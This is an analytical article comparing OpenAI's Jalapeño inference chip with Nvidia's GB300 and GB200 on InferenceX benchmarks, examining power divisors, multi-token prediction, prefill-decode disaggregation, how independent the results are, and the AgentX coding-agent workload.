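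These delays occur once per decode step, however many users share it. If GB300 loses 5.6 milliseconds per step on DeepSeek R1, the delay takes up about 95 percent of the step for a single user. At 20 tokens per second per user, a step lasts 50 milliseconds, and the same delay takes up only 11 percent. With large batches, the result depends mainly on how much arithmetic and memory traffic each chip can handle per watt, and Jalapeño's lead falls to between 1.5 and 1.9 times.

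Through software alone, Nvidia raised DeepSeek R1's single-user speed on eight B200 GPUs from 67 to 368 tokens per second. The final configuration used multi-token prediction, and the prompts were shorter than OpenAI's, so 368 isn't directly comparable with the 169 in the baseline. But because software produced this gain and the TileRT decode engine produced another, Jalapeño's lead with few users is probably the easiest for Nvidia to reduce.

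### Figures that seem to conflict

OpenAI also says that Jalapeño delivered "2.1 to 4.1 times higher performance" for highly interactive workloads. In the appendix, the ratios for the shortest TBT range from 2.7 to 4.1, with DeepSeek R1 the highest, and 2.1 doesn't appear anywhere. It may come from a separate test in which GB300 used multi-token prediction on DeepSeek R1. ServeTheHome reports that Jalapeño led that test by 1.5 times in peak throughput and 2.2 times in latency, so a TBT ratio of 2.1 would be plausible, but OpenAI doesn't confirm this. The 2.7 to 4.1 range is therefore the one to quote for ordinary decoding.

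In the published ratios, Jalapeño's lead on Kimi K2.5 is the smallest of the three models in peak throughput and second to its lead on DeepSeek R1 on the other three measures. These ratios contradict some reports. Outlook Business, drawing on an interview Ho gave to Bloomberg, wrote that Kimi showed the strongest gains, and ServeTheHome described its gap as the largest of the three.

The reports could still be right about speeds in the middle of the range. Shan and colleagues found that at 100 tokens per second per user on Kimi, Jalapeño reached more than nine times the performance of the next best chip. At the same speed on GPT-OSS, its performance can't be more than about three times GB200's. On DeepSeek R1, its performance can't be more than about 2.2 times GB300's best public result at 95 tokens per second. But that result probably includes multi-token prediction, and with ordinary decoding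 Jalapeño's lead might be larger on DeepSeek than on Kimi.

The ninefold lead and OpenAI's ratio of 3.8 for Kimi measure different things. OpenAI divided Jalapeño's fastest speed, 694 tokens per second per user, by GB300's, 182. Shan and colleagues compared throughput at a fixed speed of 100. Their figure is compatible with OpenAI's appendix. At that speed, Jalapeño's throughput must lie between 6,744 and 18,195 tokens per second per kilowatt, so a ninefold lead would put the next best chip between about 750 and 2,020. That is possible for GB300, whose throughput falls from a peak of 11,862 to 120 at its fastest speed.

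On Kimi K2.5, Jalapeño's throughput is about 1.5 times GB300's at peak, more than 9 times at 100 tokens per second per user, and 56 times at 182. The baseline has no GB300 results above 182, so no ratio can be calculated there.

OpenAI also promised less than a millisecond between tokens on frontier models in its slides, according to ServeTheHome. Of the three public models, only GPT-OSS, by far the smallest, reached that speed. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5 took more than 1.4 milliseconds per token. Shan and colleagues mention a demonstration of an internal OpenAI model at 1.2 milliseconds per token.

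## Dividing by power: package rating, measured draw and whole system

OpenAI divides throughput by each package's published power rating. This rating, the thermal design power (TDP), is the amount of heat a customer's cooling must be able to remove. It is a design limit, not a measurement of the power the chip draws. OpenAI says it used the published ratings to compare the systems consistently, and any reader can use them to check the division or undo it. One GB300, rated at 1,400 watts, therefore counts as much as two 700-watt Jalapeño chips in OpenAI's charts.

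### Tokens per joule

A watt is one joule per second, so dividing tokens per second by watts gives tokens per joule. Jalapeño's peak of 19,641 tokens per second per kilowatt on DeepSeek R1 equals 19.6 tokens per joule, and GB300's peak equals 11.8. An average request of 8,294 tokens therefore takes about 420 joules on Jalapeño and 700 on GB300, or 0.12 and 0.20 watt-hours. These figures assume that each chip draws its rated power, and a chip that draws less uses fewer joules.

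ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI said in its Hot Chips talk that it measures efficiency in tokens per joule rather than throughput per chip. Chen and colleagues prefer an equivalent measure, tokens per second per megawatt, because builders commission data centres in megawatts.

Both versions depend on how the chip is run as well as on the chip itself. Uptime Institute's *The problem with energy per token* (2026) notes that the same cluster can deliver very different amounts of output depending on its configuration. Tokens per joule also fall as the speed for each user rises, so a figure is hard to interpret without that speed.

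### The case for counting watts

According to Shan and colleagues, power limits OpenAI's data centres more than money or floor space does. The grid connection, cooling and backup generators determine how much power a site can use, and expanding them takes much longer than buying chips. Shan and colleagues say OpenAI's next goal for Jalapeño is 100 megawatts. If all of that power went to chips running at their rated power, it would support about 143,000 Jalapeño chips or 71,000 GB300s. At peak throughput on DeepSeek R1, the Jalapeño chips would process almost 2.0 billion tokens per second and the GB300s 1.2 billion.

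OpenAI reported results per kilowatt instead of per chip, which favours Jalapeño, and TechRadar sees some cherry-picking in that choice. But the measure was already in use. SemiAnalysis has reported tokens per megawatt since the benchmark's launch, and Nvidia promotes the same standard. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the Computex trade show in 2026 that with a gigawatt of power, "throughput per watt is revenue", and the company has published a post called *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*.

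Some operators ease the limit on power by building gas turbines on site instead of waiting for the grid. Shan and colleagues give the example of xAI's Colossus 2, which relies heavily on its own generation. An operator who can do this has to compare the cost of more power with the cost of more efficient chips, and tokens per joule alone isn't enough to make that comparison.

### Throughput per package

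Multiplying OpenAI's peak figures by the ratings in kilowatts gives the throughput of each package. For example, the result for DeepSeek R1 on Jalapeño is 19,641 × 0.7, or about 13,700 tokens per second.

| Peak tokens per second per package | Jalapeño | Nvidia system | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59,800 | 54,000 (GB200) | Jalapeño, by 11% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13,700 | 16,500 (GB300) | GB300, by 20% |
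| Kimi K2.5 | 12,700 | 16,600 (GB300) | GB300, by 30% |

TechRadar put GB300's lead per package at "20-25 percent", but it was 20 percent on DeepSeek R1 and 30 percent on Kimi K2.5. TechRadar also called GB300 a much more powerful chip "in all tests". That is wrong because OpenAI published no GB300 result for GPT-OSS, and on that model Jalapeño beat GB200 both per package and per watt. A GB300 might have beaten Jalapeño there. If it were 1.29 times as fast as GB200, the advantage Lambda estimated over B200 in MLPerf, it would process about 69,600 tokens per second.

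GB300's lead also applies only at peak throughput, where users get slow answers. At the fastest response speed GB300 reached on DeepSeek R1, each Jalapeño package processed about 8,600 tokens per second and each GB300 about 165. Comparing throughput per package instead of per kilowatt reduces Jalapeño's lead from 104 times to 52 times.

GB300 probably loses its throughput lead over Jalapeño at a modest speed per user. Jalapeño processes at least 8,600 tokens per second per package at any speed up to 169 tokens per second per user. In the December 2025 runs that asb tabulated, a GB200 GPU fell below 8,600 at around 45 tokens per second per user. GB300's peak throughput is about 1.4 times GB200's peak in those runs. If that ratio held at every speed, GB300's throughput would drop below Jalapeño's before 60 tokens per second per user.

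A package is also a rather arbitrary unit. GB300's package contains two large compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and Jalapeño's contains one. Per compute die, Jalapeño's peak throughput on DeepSeek R1 is 1.7 times GB300's. This matches the ratio per watt only because GB300 has twice the dies and twice the power rating.

### What the chips draw in use

OpenAI reports that Jalapeño's measured sustained power stayed at or below 550 watts, or 79 percent of its rating, on the workloads it tested. Dividing by 550 watts instead of the rating would raise Jalapeño's peak on DeepSeek R1 to about 25,000 tokens per second per kilowatt. If GB300's figure were left unchanged, Jalapeño's lead would grow from 1.7 to 2.1 times.

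That calculation would compare one chip's measured power with another chip's thermal design power (TDP). GB300 may not draw its full 1,400 watts either. Chen and colleagues explain that a system limited by memory bandwidth, as it is during most decoding, should never reach its TDP. Prefill uses the arithmetic units more heavily, so a GPU's draw depends on the phase and the batch size.

If Jalapeño draws 550 watts at its peak, the measured ratio depends on GB300 as follows:

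| GB300's average draw at its peak throughput | Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|
| 1,400 W | 2.1× |
| 1,100 W | 1.7× |
| 900 W | 1.4× |
| 660 W | None |

If GB300 drew 1,100 watts, it would be using the same share of its rated power as Jalapeño, and OpenAI's published ratio would be exactly right. Jalapeño would lose its lead only if GB300 drew less than half its rated power at full load, which seems unlikely.

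InferenceX may be able to supply the missing number. SemiAnalysis planned from the start to supplement its power ratings with measurements, and its *Public data API* now describes a field for mean measured watts per GPU in each run. According to SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token*, InferenceX also reports average power as a percentage of TDP, and withholds measured energy when a reading is invalid or its scope is unclear.

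Anyone can export these readings for a chosen model and request length. SemiAnalysis's example has the right request lengths, with prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024, but it uses DeepSeek V4 Pro rather than R1. The same export for R1 would show whether valid readings exist for GB300. Neither OpenAI nor Shan and colleagues quote such a reading, so there is no measured ratio to compare with the published 1.7.

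Measuring the GB300's power draw would not be enough for a fair comparison, because OpenAI gives only a single ceiling for Jalapeño across all its tests. The comparison needs the average draw of both chips at the points being compared. Jalapeño may use well under 550 watts with one user, when its arithmetic units are mostly idle. Both measurements must also cover the same parts. If only one included the losses in the circuits that lower the voltage for the chip, some of the difference would come from where the power was measured.

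The gap between rating and draw also affects how many chips an operator can install. According to NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, the company's power-management technology lets operators fit up to 40 percent more GPUs into the same megawatt budget. Nvidia presented this with Vera Rubin, the generation after GB300, and the full gain may not be available on older racks. OpenAI could do something similar, since a given power budget fits 27 percent more chips at 550 watts each than at 700. If both companies got the full gain without slowing any chip, Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1 would be about 1.5 times.

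### The rest of the rack

Accelerators account for 50 to 70 percent of a data centre's power, according to *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), a study of energy use in inference. A package rating leaves out the remaining 30 to 50 percent, which both chips need to run.

Shan and colleagues put the rack of 128 Jalapeño chips at 130 kilowatts. The host rack beside it draws about 31 kilowatts in production, so the two racks together come to roughly 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. Lenovo, which sells Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, specifies a TDP of 135 kilowatts for the whole rack and a peak of up to 155. The TDP works out to about 1.88 kilowatts for each of the 72 GPUs.

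| | Jalapeño, two racks | GB300, one rack |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 128 | 72 |
| Sum of package ratings | 90 kW | 101 kW |
| Power of the whole system | 160 kW | 135 kW |
| Other equipment, per accelerator | 0.55 kW | 0.48 kW |
| Peak tokens per second on DeepSeek R1 | 1.76 million | 1.19 million |
| Tokens per second per kW | 11,000 | 8,800 |

The Jalapeño pair does 48 percent more work than the GB300 rack and uses 19 percent more power, so it does about 1.25 times as much work per watt, compared with 1.7 times in OpenAI's chart. The lead is smaller because the other equipment needs about half a kilowatt per accelerator in both systems, which adds almost 80 percent to Jalapeño's 700-watt rating but only about a third to the GB300's 1,400-watt rating.

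This estimate assumes that every chip in a full rack works as fast as the chips in the tests. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many it used, and Nvidia's entries often used only part of a rack. It also combines figures of different kinds. Lenovo's 135 kilowatts is a design rating, while the 160 for Jalapeño includes the hosts' draw in production. Shan and colleagues give 50 kilowatts as the provisioned power of the host rack, the amount an operator sets aside for it. Other combinations give these results:

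| Jalapeño | GB300 | Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 180 kW, hosts at provisioned power | 135 kW, TDP | 1.11× |
| 160 kW, hosts at production draw | 135 kW, TDP | 1.25× |
| 180 kW, hosts at provisioned power | 155 kW, peak | 1.28× |
| 160 kW, hosts at production draw | 155 kW, peak | 1.44× |

The last row favors Jalapeño because it compares a typical draw for the hosts with the Nvidia rack's maximum draw. The first row may understate Jalapeño's lead. Jalapeño leads in all four rows, and the pair of racks would have to draw about 200 kilowatts for GB300 to match it.

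The two systems are closer on Kimi K2.5. Jalapeño does 1.5 times as much work as GB300 per package watt, but that ratio falls to 1.15 if Jalapeño's rack draws 160 kilowatts and GB300's draws 135, and to 1.02 if Jalapeño's draws 180. Given the uncertainty in the power figures, 1.02 is a tie. The 1.5 ratio holds for the packages but probably not for the racks.

### All-in utility power

SemiAnalysis uses a still wider boundary in its own charts, "all-in provisioned utility" power, which is all the power a site must be able to draw from its electricity supply. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from critical IT power, which excludes building overhead such as distribution losses and cooling towers. That overhead varies from site to site, so SemiAnalysis assumes a representative data centre. SemiAnalysis' *Tokens per megawatt* calls chip TDP less useful for planning a facility because it covers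 only the accelerator.

By this measure, SemiAnalysis puts NVIDIA's GB300 at 2.12 kilowatts per chip, about 13 percent more than Lenovo's rack figure. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives 1.87 kilowatts for GB200. Adding the same 13 percent to Jalapeño's 1.25 kilowatts would give about 1.41. Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1 would stay at 1.25 times, because both chips' power figures would rise by the same percentage, and its lead over GB200 on GPT-OSS would be about 1.5 times instead of 1.9.

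Jalapeño's rack power of 1.25 kilowatts isn't directly comparable with GB300's 2.12 kilowatts, because only the GB300 figure includes the building's cooling. Comparing them would raise Jalapeño's lead to 1.4 times. Jalapeño would lose its lead on DeepSeek R1 only if its all-in power reached about 1.77 kilowatts per chip, 42 percent more than its rack figure.

Shan and colleagues' main chart plots tokens per second per all-in utility megawatt against speed per user. Jalapeño leads Blackwell across almost the whole range, even though it used ordinary decoding and the other chips used their best settings with multi-token prediction. OpenAI supplied the Jalapeño throughput, so the chart isn't independent evidence of the chip's speed. But it is good evidence that the lead doesn't come from a favorable choice of divisor, because SemiAnalysis decided which power to count and applied the same rule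 to every system.

### Choosing a divisor

The table gives Jalapeño's peak throughput on DeepSeek R1 as a multiple of GB300's for each divisor. A value below 1 means GB300 is ahead.

| Divisor | Jalapeño | GB300 | Ratio | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of packages | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | Getting the most from a fixed number of chips |
| Package rating | 0.70 kW | 1.40 kW | 1.67 | Comparing chip designs from public specifications |
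| Measured chip power | At most 0.55 kW | No published figure | Unknown; 1.67 if GB300 draws 1.10 kW | Estimating the chips' electricity use |
| Rack power | 1.25 kW | 1.88 kW | 1.25 | Filling a hall with a fixed supply to its racks |
| All-in utility power | About 1.41 kW, estimated | 2.12 kW | About 1.25 | Planning a site with a fixed grid connection |
| Hourly cost | No published figure | $2.31 | Above 1 if Jalapeño costs less than $1.93 | Spending a fixed budget |

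OpenAI's sites are short of power, so the two rows near 1.25 are the most relevant to its decision. In those rows, Jalapeño still leads, but by about a quarter rather than two-thirds.

The first row may matter more to OpenAI at the start. Shan and colleagues expect production to increase gradually during 2027, with most chips arriving towards the end of the year. Until then, the number of Jalapeño chips could limit OpenAI's output more than the power available for them does.

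A buyer with a fixed budget would care much less about the power figures. Chen and colleagues estimate that data-centre rent and electricity make up less than 20 percent of the total cost of owning a GPU. With a lead of 1.25 times per kilowatt, each token takes 20 percent less power, which would save less than 4 percent of that total. The price of the chip matters far more. The $2.31 in the table is SemiAnalysis's estimate of what a GB300 costs per hour for a very large company that owns it. At its peak on DeepSeek R1, a Jalapeño package does 83 percent as much work as a GB300, so it has to cost less than $1.93 an hour to produce cheaper tokens. On Kimi K2.5, it has to cost less than about $1.77.

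## Repeating the DeepSeek test against GB300 with multi-token prediction

OpenAI ran Jalapeño with ordinary decoding, in which each pass of the large model gives a user one token. Operators of Nvidia hardware commonly use speculative decoding instead, which can yield several tokens per pass. Patel and colleagues found that the cheapest ways to serve DeepSeek R1 at high speeds per user all used it. OpenAI therefore also compared Jalapeño with a GB300 that used speculative decoding, but only on DeepSeek R1, and Jalapeño still won by a smaller margin.

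### How speculative decoding works

A small draft model writes the next few tokens one at a time, which takes little compute because the model is small. The large model then checks them all in a single pass. It can check them in parallel, as in prefill, because the tokens already exist. OpenAI's slide, as ServeTheHome describes it, shows the draft model running seven times and then the large model running once, which produces up to eight tokens.

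If the large model accepts the first three draft tokens but rejects the fourth, the server keeps those three, replaces the fourth with the large model's own token, and discards the remaining drafts because they build on the rejected one. That pass produces four tokens. If the large model accepts all seven drafts, the pass also produces the token after them, for a total of eight. If it rejects the first draft, the pass still produces one token, as in ordinary decoding. With a strict acceptance rule, the answer is as good as the one the large model would have written alone.

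Multi-token prediction (MTP) builds drafting into the large model. Extra prediction heads, small components trained with the rest of the model, propose the next tokens from the model's internal representation. Patel and colleagues note that these proposals match the large model's choices better than a separate draft model's do, and that the operator has no second model to run. OpenAI uses the name MTP on its slide for a scheme with a draft model, but the arithmetic is the same.

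Let *a* be the chance that the large model accepts a draft, given that it accepted all the earlier ones, and *k* the number of drafts. A pass always yields one token. It yields a second with probability *a*, a third with probability *a*², and so on up to *a*^*k*. The sum is:

**expected tokens per pass = 1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)**

With seven drafts and an acceptance rate of 0.8, this gives (1 − 0.168) / 0.2, or about 4.2 tokens per pass. At 0.6 it gives (1 − 0.017) / 0.4, or about 2.5. The last four drafts add little at the lower rate, since three would already yield about 2.2 tokens. Real acceptance rates vary with the text and usually fall for later drafts, so the formula is only a rough guide.

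### Why busy chips gain less

With one user, a decode step consists mostly of reading weights and waiting, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle and checking eight tokens takes little longer than producing one. With hundreds of users, the arithmetic units are already busy, and every rejected draft uses time that could have gone to producing another user's token.

The table shows the effect on the invented server from the first section, which needs 10 milliseconds per step to read the weights, plus 0.25 milliseconds per user. It assumes that drafting takes no time, that the acceptance rate is 0.8, and that the 0.25 milliseconds is all arithmetic, so it rises to 2 milliseconds when the server checks eight tokens per user.

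| Users | Tokens per second per user, ordinary decoding | With one draft per pass | With seven drafts per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 171 | 347 |
| 40 | 50 | 60 | 46 |
| 360 | 10 | 9.5 | 5.7 |

Drafting seven tokens makes a single user's answer 3.6 times faster, but at 40 users it slows everyone down, while drafting one token still helps. An operator would draft fewer tokens as the load grows and eventually stop drafting. The example somewhat overstates the slowdown, because part of the time per user goes to reading that user's KV cache, which all the drafted tokens share.

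Mixture-of-experts models gain less from multi-token prediction, even with few users. DeepSeek R1 sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer. If the router chose at random, the eight tokens in a check would need about 57 different experts per layer, and the chips would have to read roughly 160 billion parameters instead of 37 billion. Patel and colleagues cite results for Mixtral, an older model of this type, in which the extra reading offset much of the saving.

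### Which comparisons used it

According to ServeTheHome's account of the slides, Jalapeño used single-token prediction while the Nvidia baselines used multi-token prediction. The appendix to OpenAI's post labels all three main comparisons "STP", for single-token prediction. That label doesn't establish whether the Nvidia baselines also used single-token prediction, because it may describe only the Jalapeño runs, as "MXFP4" on the same charts probably does.

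The separate DeepSeek comparison shows that the main GB300 baseline did not use multi-token prediction (MTP). ServeTheHome reports that two later slides compared single-token Jalapeño with multi-token GB300, and that Jalapeño's lead was smaller than in the main comparison. If the main baseline had already used MTP, the ratios would have been the same. ServeTheHome's general statement about MTP, typed live during the talk, probably describes the later comparison.

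Prices from February 2026 support the same conclusion. On the 8k/1k workload at 150 tokens per second per user, Patel and colleagues put GB300's cost for DeepSeek R1 at about $2.35 per million tokens without MTP and $0.11 with it. At roughly $2.31 per GPU-hour, those costs correspond to about 270 tokens per second per GPU without MTP and 5,800 with it. OpenAI's main baseline is 165 tokens per second per GPU at a slightly higher speed per user, so it clearly belongs to the curve without MTP.

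OpenAI reported no second comparison for Kimi K2.5 or GPT-OSS. GB300's shortest time between tokens on Kimi K2.5 is close to its time on DeepSeek R1, and the two models have the same number of layers, so the Kimi baseline probably used ordinary decoding as well. For GPT-OSS, the main evidence that the baseline used ordinary decoding is the label.

### The result

ServeTheHome gives only the ratios from the two slides, and OpenAI left this comparison out of its post. Readers can still estimate the GB300 values if OpenAI used the same Jalapeño runs in both comparisons.

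| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 with ordinary decoding | GB300 with MTP |
|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño's lead in peak throughput per kW | 1.7× | about 1.5× |
| Jalapeño's lead in end-to-end latency | 3.6× | 2.2× |
| GB300's peak, mixed tokens per second per kW | 11,781 | about 13,100 (estimated) |
| GB300's latency | 5.99 s | about 3.6 s (estimated) |

Because the ratios are rounded, the true peak throughput could be from 12,700 to 13,500 and the latency from 3.5 to 3.7 seconds. On these estimates, MTP raised GB300's peak throughput by about 11 percent and cut its latency by about 40 percent. This fits the expected pattern, in which MTP helps a system with few users much more than a busy one.

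If GB300 still needed about 0.56 seconds to produce the first token, it decoded the rest at about 300 tokens per second, 1.8 times its speed without MTP. Drafting one extra token per pass would give that speedup if four out of five drafts were accepted and drafting and checking took no extra time.

For someone choosing a system to serve DeepSeek R1, this comparison is more useful than the main one, because anyone who needs fast answers would turn MTP on with a GB300. It also leaves Jalapeño with a lead at peak throughput small enough to depend on how power is counted. The lead of 1.5 still uses only package power ratings. With the rack power from the previous section, 160 kilowatts for a pair of Jalapeño racks and 135 for a GB300 rack, it falls to about 1.1, and with the higher estimate of 180 kilowatts for Jalapeño, the two systems tie. The latency lead of 2.2 doesn't depend on how power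 is counted.

### Whether random prompts give realistic acceptance rates

The gain from drafting depends on how predictable the answer is. InferenceX sends prompts of random tokens, and a model's reply to nonsense could be easier or harder to draft than real text. The difference could be large, since a seven-draft pass produces about 40 percent fewer tokens if the acceptance rate falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

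Patel and colleagues found that the distribution of acceptance on their random prompts was very similar to that on MTBench, a set of chat questions, and concluded that their benchmark is a good proxy for real use. But they used the 1k/1k workload, not the 8k/1k that OpenAI used, and chat questions aren't representative of code or long documents, so AgentX is a better test.

An engine can also raise its acceptance rate by loosening the rule to keep drafts that the large model would have rejected. This speeds up the engine but makes its answers worse. InferenceX checks accuracy partly to catch such settings. Patel and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy from MTP on DeepSeek R1.

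Only GB300 drafted tokens in OpenAI's comparison, so any error affects only GB300's results. If real text were harder to draft than random prompts, GB300 would lose some of its gain from drafting, and Jalapeño's latency lead would be between 2.2 and 3.6. If real text were easier, the lead would be below 2.2.

### The projected gain for Jalapeño

OpenAI projected in its slides that MTP would improve Jalapeño's latency by another 3 to 5 times at the same efficiency. It has published no measurement of this.

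The projection only makes sense if it refers to the time between tokens. Jalapeño's 1.65 seconds on DeepSeek R1 includes an estimated 0.33 seconds before the first token, which drafting doesn't shorten. A fivefold cut in the whole latency would leave only 0.33 seconds, with no time for decoding. If the time between tokens fell by a factor of three, the complete answer would take about 0.77 seconds, and with a factor of five about 0.59 seconds, so it would arrive 2.1 to 2.8 times sooner.

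A threefold speedup from multi-token prediction looks feasible for a single user. Jalapeño takes 1.43 milliseconds for one pass of DeepSeek R1. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, drafting seven tokens and checking them yields an average of 4.2 tokens, so the whole cycle can take up to 1.98 milliseconds and still triple the speed. That leaves 0.55 milliseconds for the drafts and any extra work in the check. Jalapeño needs about 0.023 milliseconds per layer of the model, so running a one-layer draft head seven times would take about 0.16 milliseconds. Reading the additional experts during the check would add about 0.13 milliseconds on 32 chips or 0.53 on eight. The total would be about 0.29 milliseconds on 32 chips, which fits, and 0.69 on eight, which doesn't quite fit.

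A fivefold gain is much harder to reach. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, it would require a cycle shorter than the large model's pass alone. Even on 32 chips, it would require an acceptance rate of about 0.92. OpenAI also assumes a fivefold gain from speculation in its theoretical ceilings for its 128-chip rack, which rise to 5,000–10,000 tokens per second per user. OpenAI could train draft models for its own large models and perhaps reach higher acceptance rates than DeepSeek's heads, but it has published none.

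Measured gains on Nvidia's hardware are lower. LMSYS found that MTP multiplied GB300's speed per user on DeepSeek R1 by 1.87 at nearly the same throughput per GPU, with prompts of 128,000 tokens and answers of 8,000. Comparing GB300's public curve, which probably includes MTP, with the December 2025 runs on GB200 without it gives a rough estimate for OpenAI's request lengths. At about 4,700 tokens per second per GPU, GB300 gives each user 167 tokens per second, 2.8 times the roughly 60 that GB200 gave. Some of that difference comes from the newer chip and eight months of software work.

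Shan and colleagues also use the range of 3 to 5 for the reduction in cost per token, but that reduction varies far more, so a single range can't describe it for every service. The GB300 prices above differ by a factor of 21 because a GB300 without MTP has almost no throughput left at 150 tokens per second per user. At peak throughput, the estimated gain of 11 percent would cut the cost by about a tenth.

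The most cautious forecast is that MTP would help Jalapeño about as much as it helped GB300. Jalapeño's peak throughput would then rise by 11 percent and it would decode 1.8 times as fast, for a latency of about 1.1 seconds. Its lead over GB300 with MTP would return to about 1.7 times in peak throughput and 3.4 times in latency, close to the ratios OpenAI published for ordinary decoding. Those ratios are therefore a reasonable guess at how the chips would compare if both used MTP, though OpenAI has yet to show that Jalapeño can do so.

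### Running prefill and decode on separate chips

Jalapeño also ran without disaggregation, which GB300 probably used. Disaggregation processes prompts and generates answers on separate chips, so new prompts don't interrupt answers in progress. Engines that run both phases on the same chips can reduce the interruptions by splitting long prompts into chunks and processing them between decode steps, but the phases still compete for the chips.

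Disaggregation also lets the prefill and decode groups use different layouts and batch sizes. Patel and colleagues found that disaggregated GPUs had higher total throughput than GPUs doing both jobs at almost all speeds per user. But the benefit depends on good software. On AMD's MI355X, disaggregation helped only with large batches and slow answers, probably because the kernels were poorly optimised. Patel and colleagues also list OpenAI among the labs that use disaggregation in production, so OpenAI's decision against it for Jalapeño doesn't mean it rejects the method in general.

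OpenAI's first objection is that the cache has to move. Patel and colleagues put the cache for an 8,192-token prompt on DeepSeek R1 at roughly 500 MB. Sending it takes 5 to 10 milliseconds over the network between Nvidia servers, which carries 50 to 100 GB/s per GPU, and the links inside a GB300 rack are about ten times faster. Either delay is negligible in an answer that takes seconds. For a prompt of 128,000 tokens, the cache would be nearly 8 GB and the slower network would need 80 to 160 milliseconds, which a user might notice. Moving the cache also takes power and adds another part that can fail. Shan and colleagues consider these drawbacks acceptable in some cases, because moving caches can keep more of the hardware busy.

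The second objection, that disaggregation can leave chips idle, is stronger. A system of 100 chips might use 60 for prefill and 40 for decode, with both groups fully busy. If answers grow so that each request needs 50 percent more decoding, the decode group can handle only 67 percent as many requests as before, and a third of the prefill group's capacity goes unused. If all 100 chips did both jobs, they could handle 83 percent as many. Disaggregation would have to make the chips 25 percent more efficient to match that.

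The best split also changes with the speed an operator wants to offer, even when request lengths stay the same. In InferenceX's 8k/1k recipes, the highest-throughput entries have as many as four prefill groups for each decode group, while the entries with the fastest answers have up to four decode groups for each prefill group.

But an operator whose chips are all identical can move them from one group to the other. SemiAnalysis's article on the TileRT decode engine describes shifting GPU capacity between roles in software as demand changes through the day. OpenAI's slide on idle accelerators was aimed at fleets with specialised chips for each phase, which can't change roles. A fleet of GB300s doesn't have that problem, although its operator still has to predict demand and keep some spare capacity in both groups. Because Jalapeño chips can also take either role, OpenAI could disaggregate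 them later without new hardware.

Speculative decoding gives OpenAI another reason to keep the work on the same group of chips. The draft model and the large model exchange tokens in every cycle, which on Jalapeño would last about two milliseconds. Shan and colleagues warn that putting the two models on separate groups of chips could use up the time that drafting saves. Their warning doesn't apply to prefill, which an operator could still move to other chips.

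Shan and colleagues expect disaggregation to work best where demand is large, stable and predictable, especially on GPUs, which need big batches of one kind of work to reach good throughput. Jalapeño needs it less because it handles small batches well. But the 8k/1k workload suits disaggregation so well that Jalapeño's results without it are probably not the best it could achieve on this benchmark.

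## What outsiders checked, and what was not tested

The outside evidence for Jalapeño's results comes from SemiAnalysis, whose staff OpenAI invited into its labs to inspect the chip and see it run InferenceX. Shan and colleagues write that they "ran the benchmark with OpenAI engineers in the lab". They are more exact in their caveats, where they state that OpenAI provided all the numbers and that they verified InferenceX runs in person but did not run the full suite. These descriptions could both be true if they took part in some runs and OpenAI sent the complete results separately. They do mention receiving successive batches of files from the Jalapeño team.

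They report seeing over 700 tokens per second for one user on DeepSeek R1 and about 1,400 on GPT-OSS, close to OpenAI's published 700 and 1,459. A visitor can easily check these speeds, but peak throughput per kilowatt is harder to check because it depends on the number of chips in use and on runs at many settings. The visit makes it very unlikely that OpenAI invented the results or took them from a simulator, and the accuracy scores that SemiAnalysis confirmed make broken software unlikely too. But the visit could not easily have revealed whether OpenAI picked its best chips or left out runs that went badly.

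| Kind of evidence | Who runs the test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own claim | The company alone | Jalapeño's wider lead on OpenAI's own models |
| Witnessed test | The company, with outsiders present | Jalapeño on the three open models |
| Public run | The benchmark's operator, with public logs | Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 entries |
| Independent replication | Someone else, on their own hardware | None for Jalapeño |

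Some reports describe the results as more independent than they were. Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI's Jalapeño inference chip beats Nvidia's Blackwell in first published benchmarks* called them SemiAnalysis's "independent InferenceX tests". The benchmark is independent of OpenAI, but the Jalapeño runs were not, although people outside OpenAI did check some of the work.

The full suite also includes short chats (1k/1k) and long reasoning (1k/8k), but OpenAI published results for neither. Long answers would probably suit Jalapeño, since its weak point on GPT-OSS seems to be the wait for the first token. If the time between tokens stayed the same on 1k/8k, its latency lead over GB200 on that model would rise from 1.7 times to about 2.5 times or more.

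### AgentX

Shan and colleagues had seen no Jalapeño results on AgentX, their preferred workload for comparing chips. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) announced version 1.0 of the workload in *AgentX* on 24 August, the day before OpenAI published its results. Engineers at Nvidia, AMD and several software projects had already been tuning for it, while OpenAI had had working chips for only three months. The missing results are a gap in the evidence but don't suggest that Jalapeño did badly.

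SemiAnalysis built the workload by recording its own employees' sessions with coding agents. It collected more than 8,000 sessions, and AgentX replays 393 of them, all from Anthropic's Claude Code. At each turn, a coding agent sends the model the whole history of the session plus anything new, such as the output of a test, so the prompt keeps growing.

To protect its employees' privacy, SemiAnalysis replaced each block of 64 tokens with a code that depends on the block and everything before it. The replay program fills the blocks with synthetic text. Prompts that began with the same text in the original session still begin with the same tokens, so a server can reuse its KV cache as it could with the original text.

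The program keeps a fixed number of sessions active, waits for the recorded time between turns, and starts subagents (helpers with their own separate context) where the original session did. Each session begins partway through, so the server already has some of the session's history in the cache.

| | 8k/1k | AgentX |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per request | 7,373 on average | 142,000 at the median |
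| Output tokens per request | 922 on average | 444 at the median |
| Turns per session | 1 | Often tens or hundreds |
| Input the server could reuse | None | 99.2% at the median |
| Pause between turns | None | 3.84 seconds at the median |
| Sessions with subagents | None | 44% |

SemiAnalysis calculated the reuse figure as a theoretical ceiling. At that ceiling, a server has to process only about 1,100 new tokens of a typical 142,000-token prompt. If the hit rate falls to 95 percent, it has to process about 7,100, more than six times as many. If the server loses the cache, it has to process all 142,000, so the quality of the cache can matter more than the speed of the chip.

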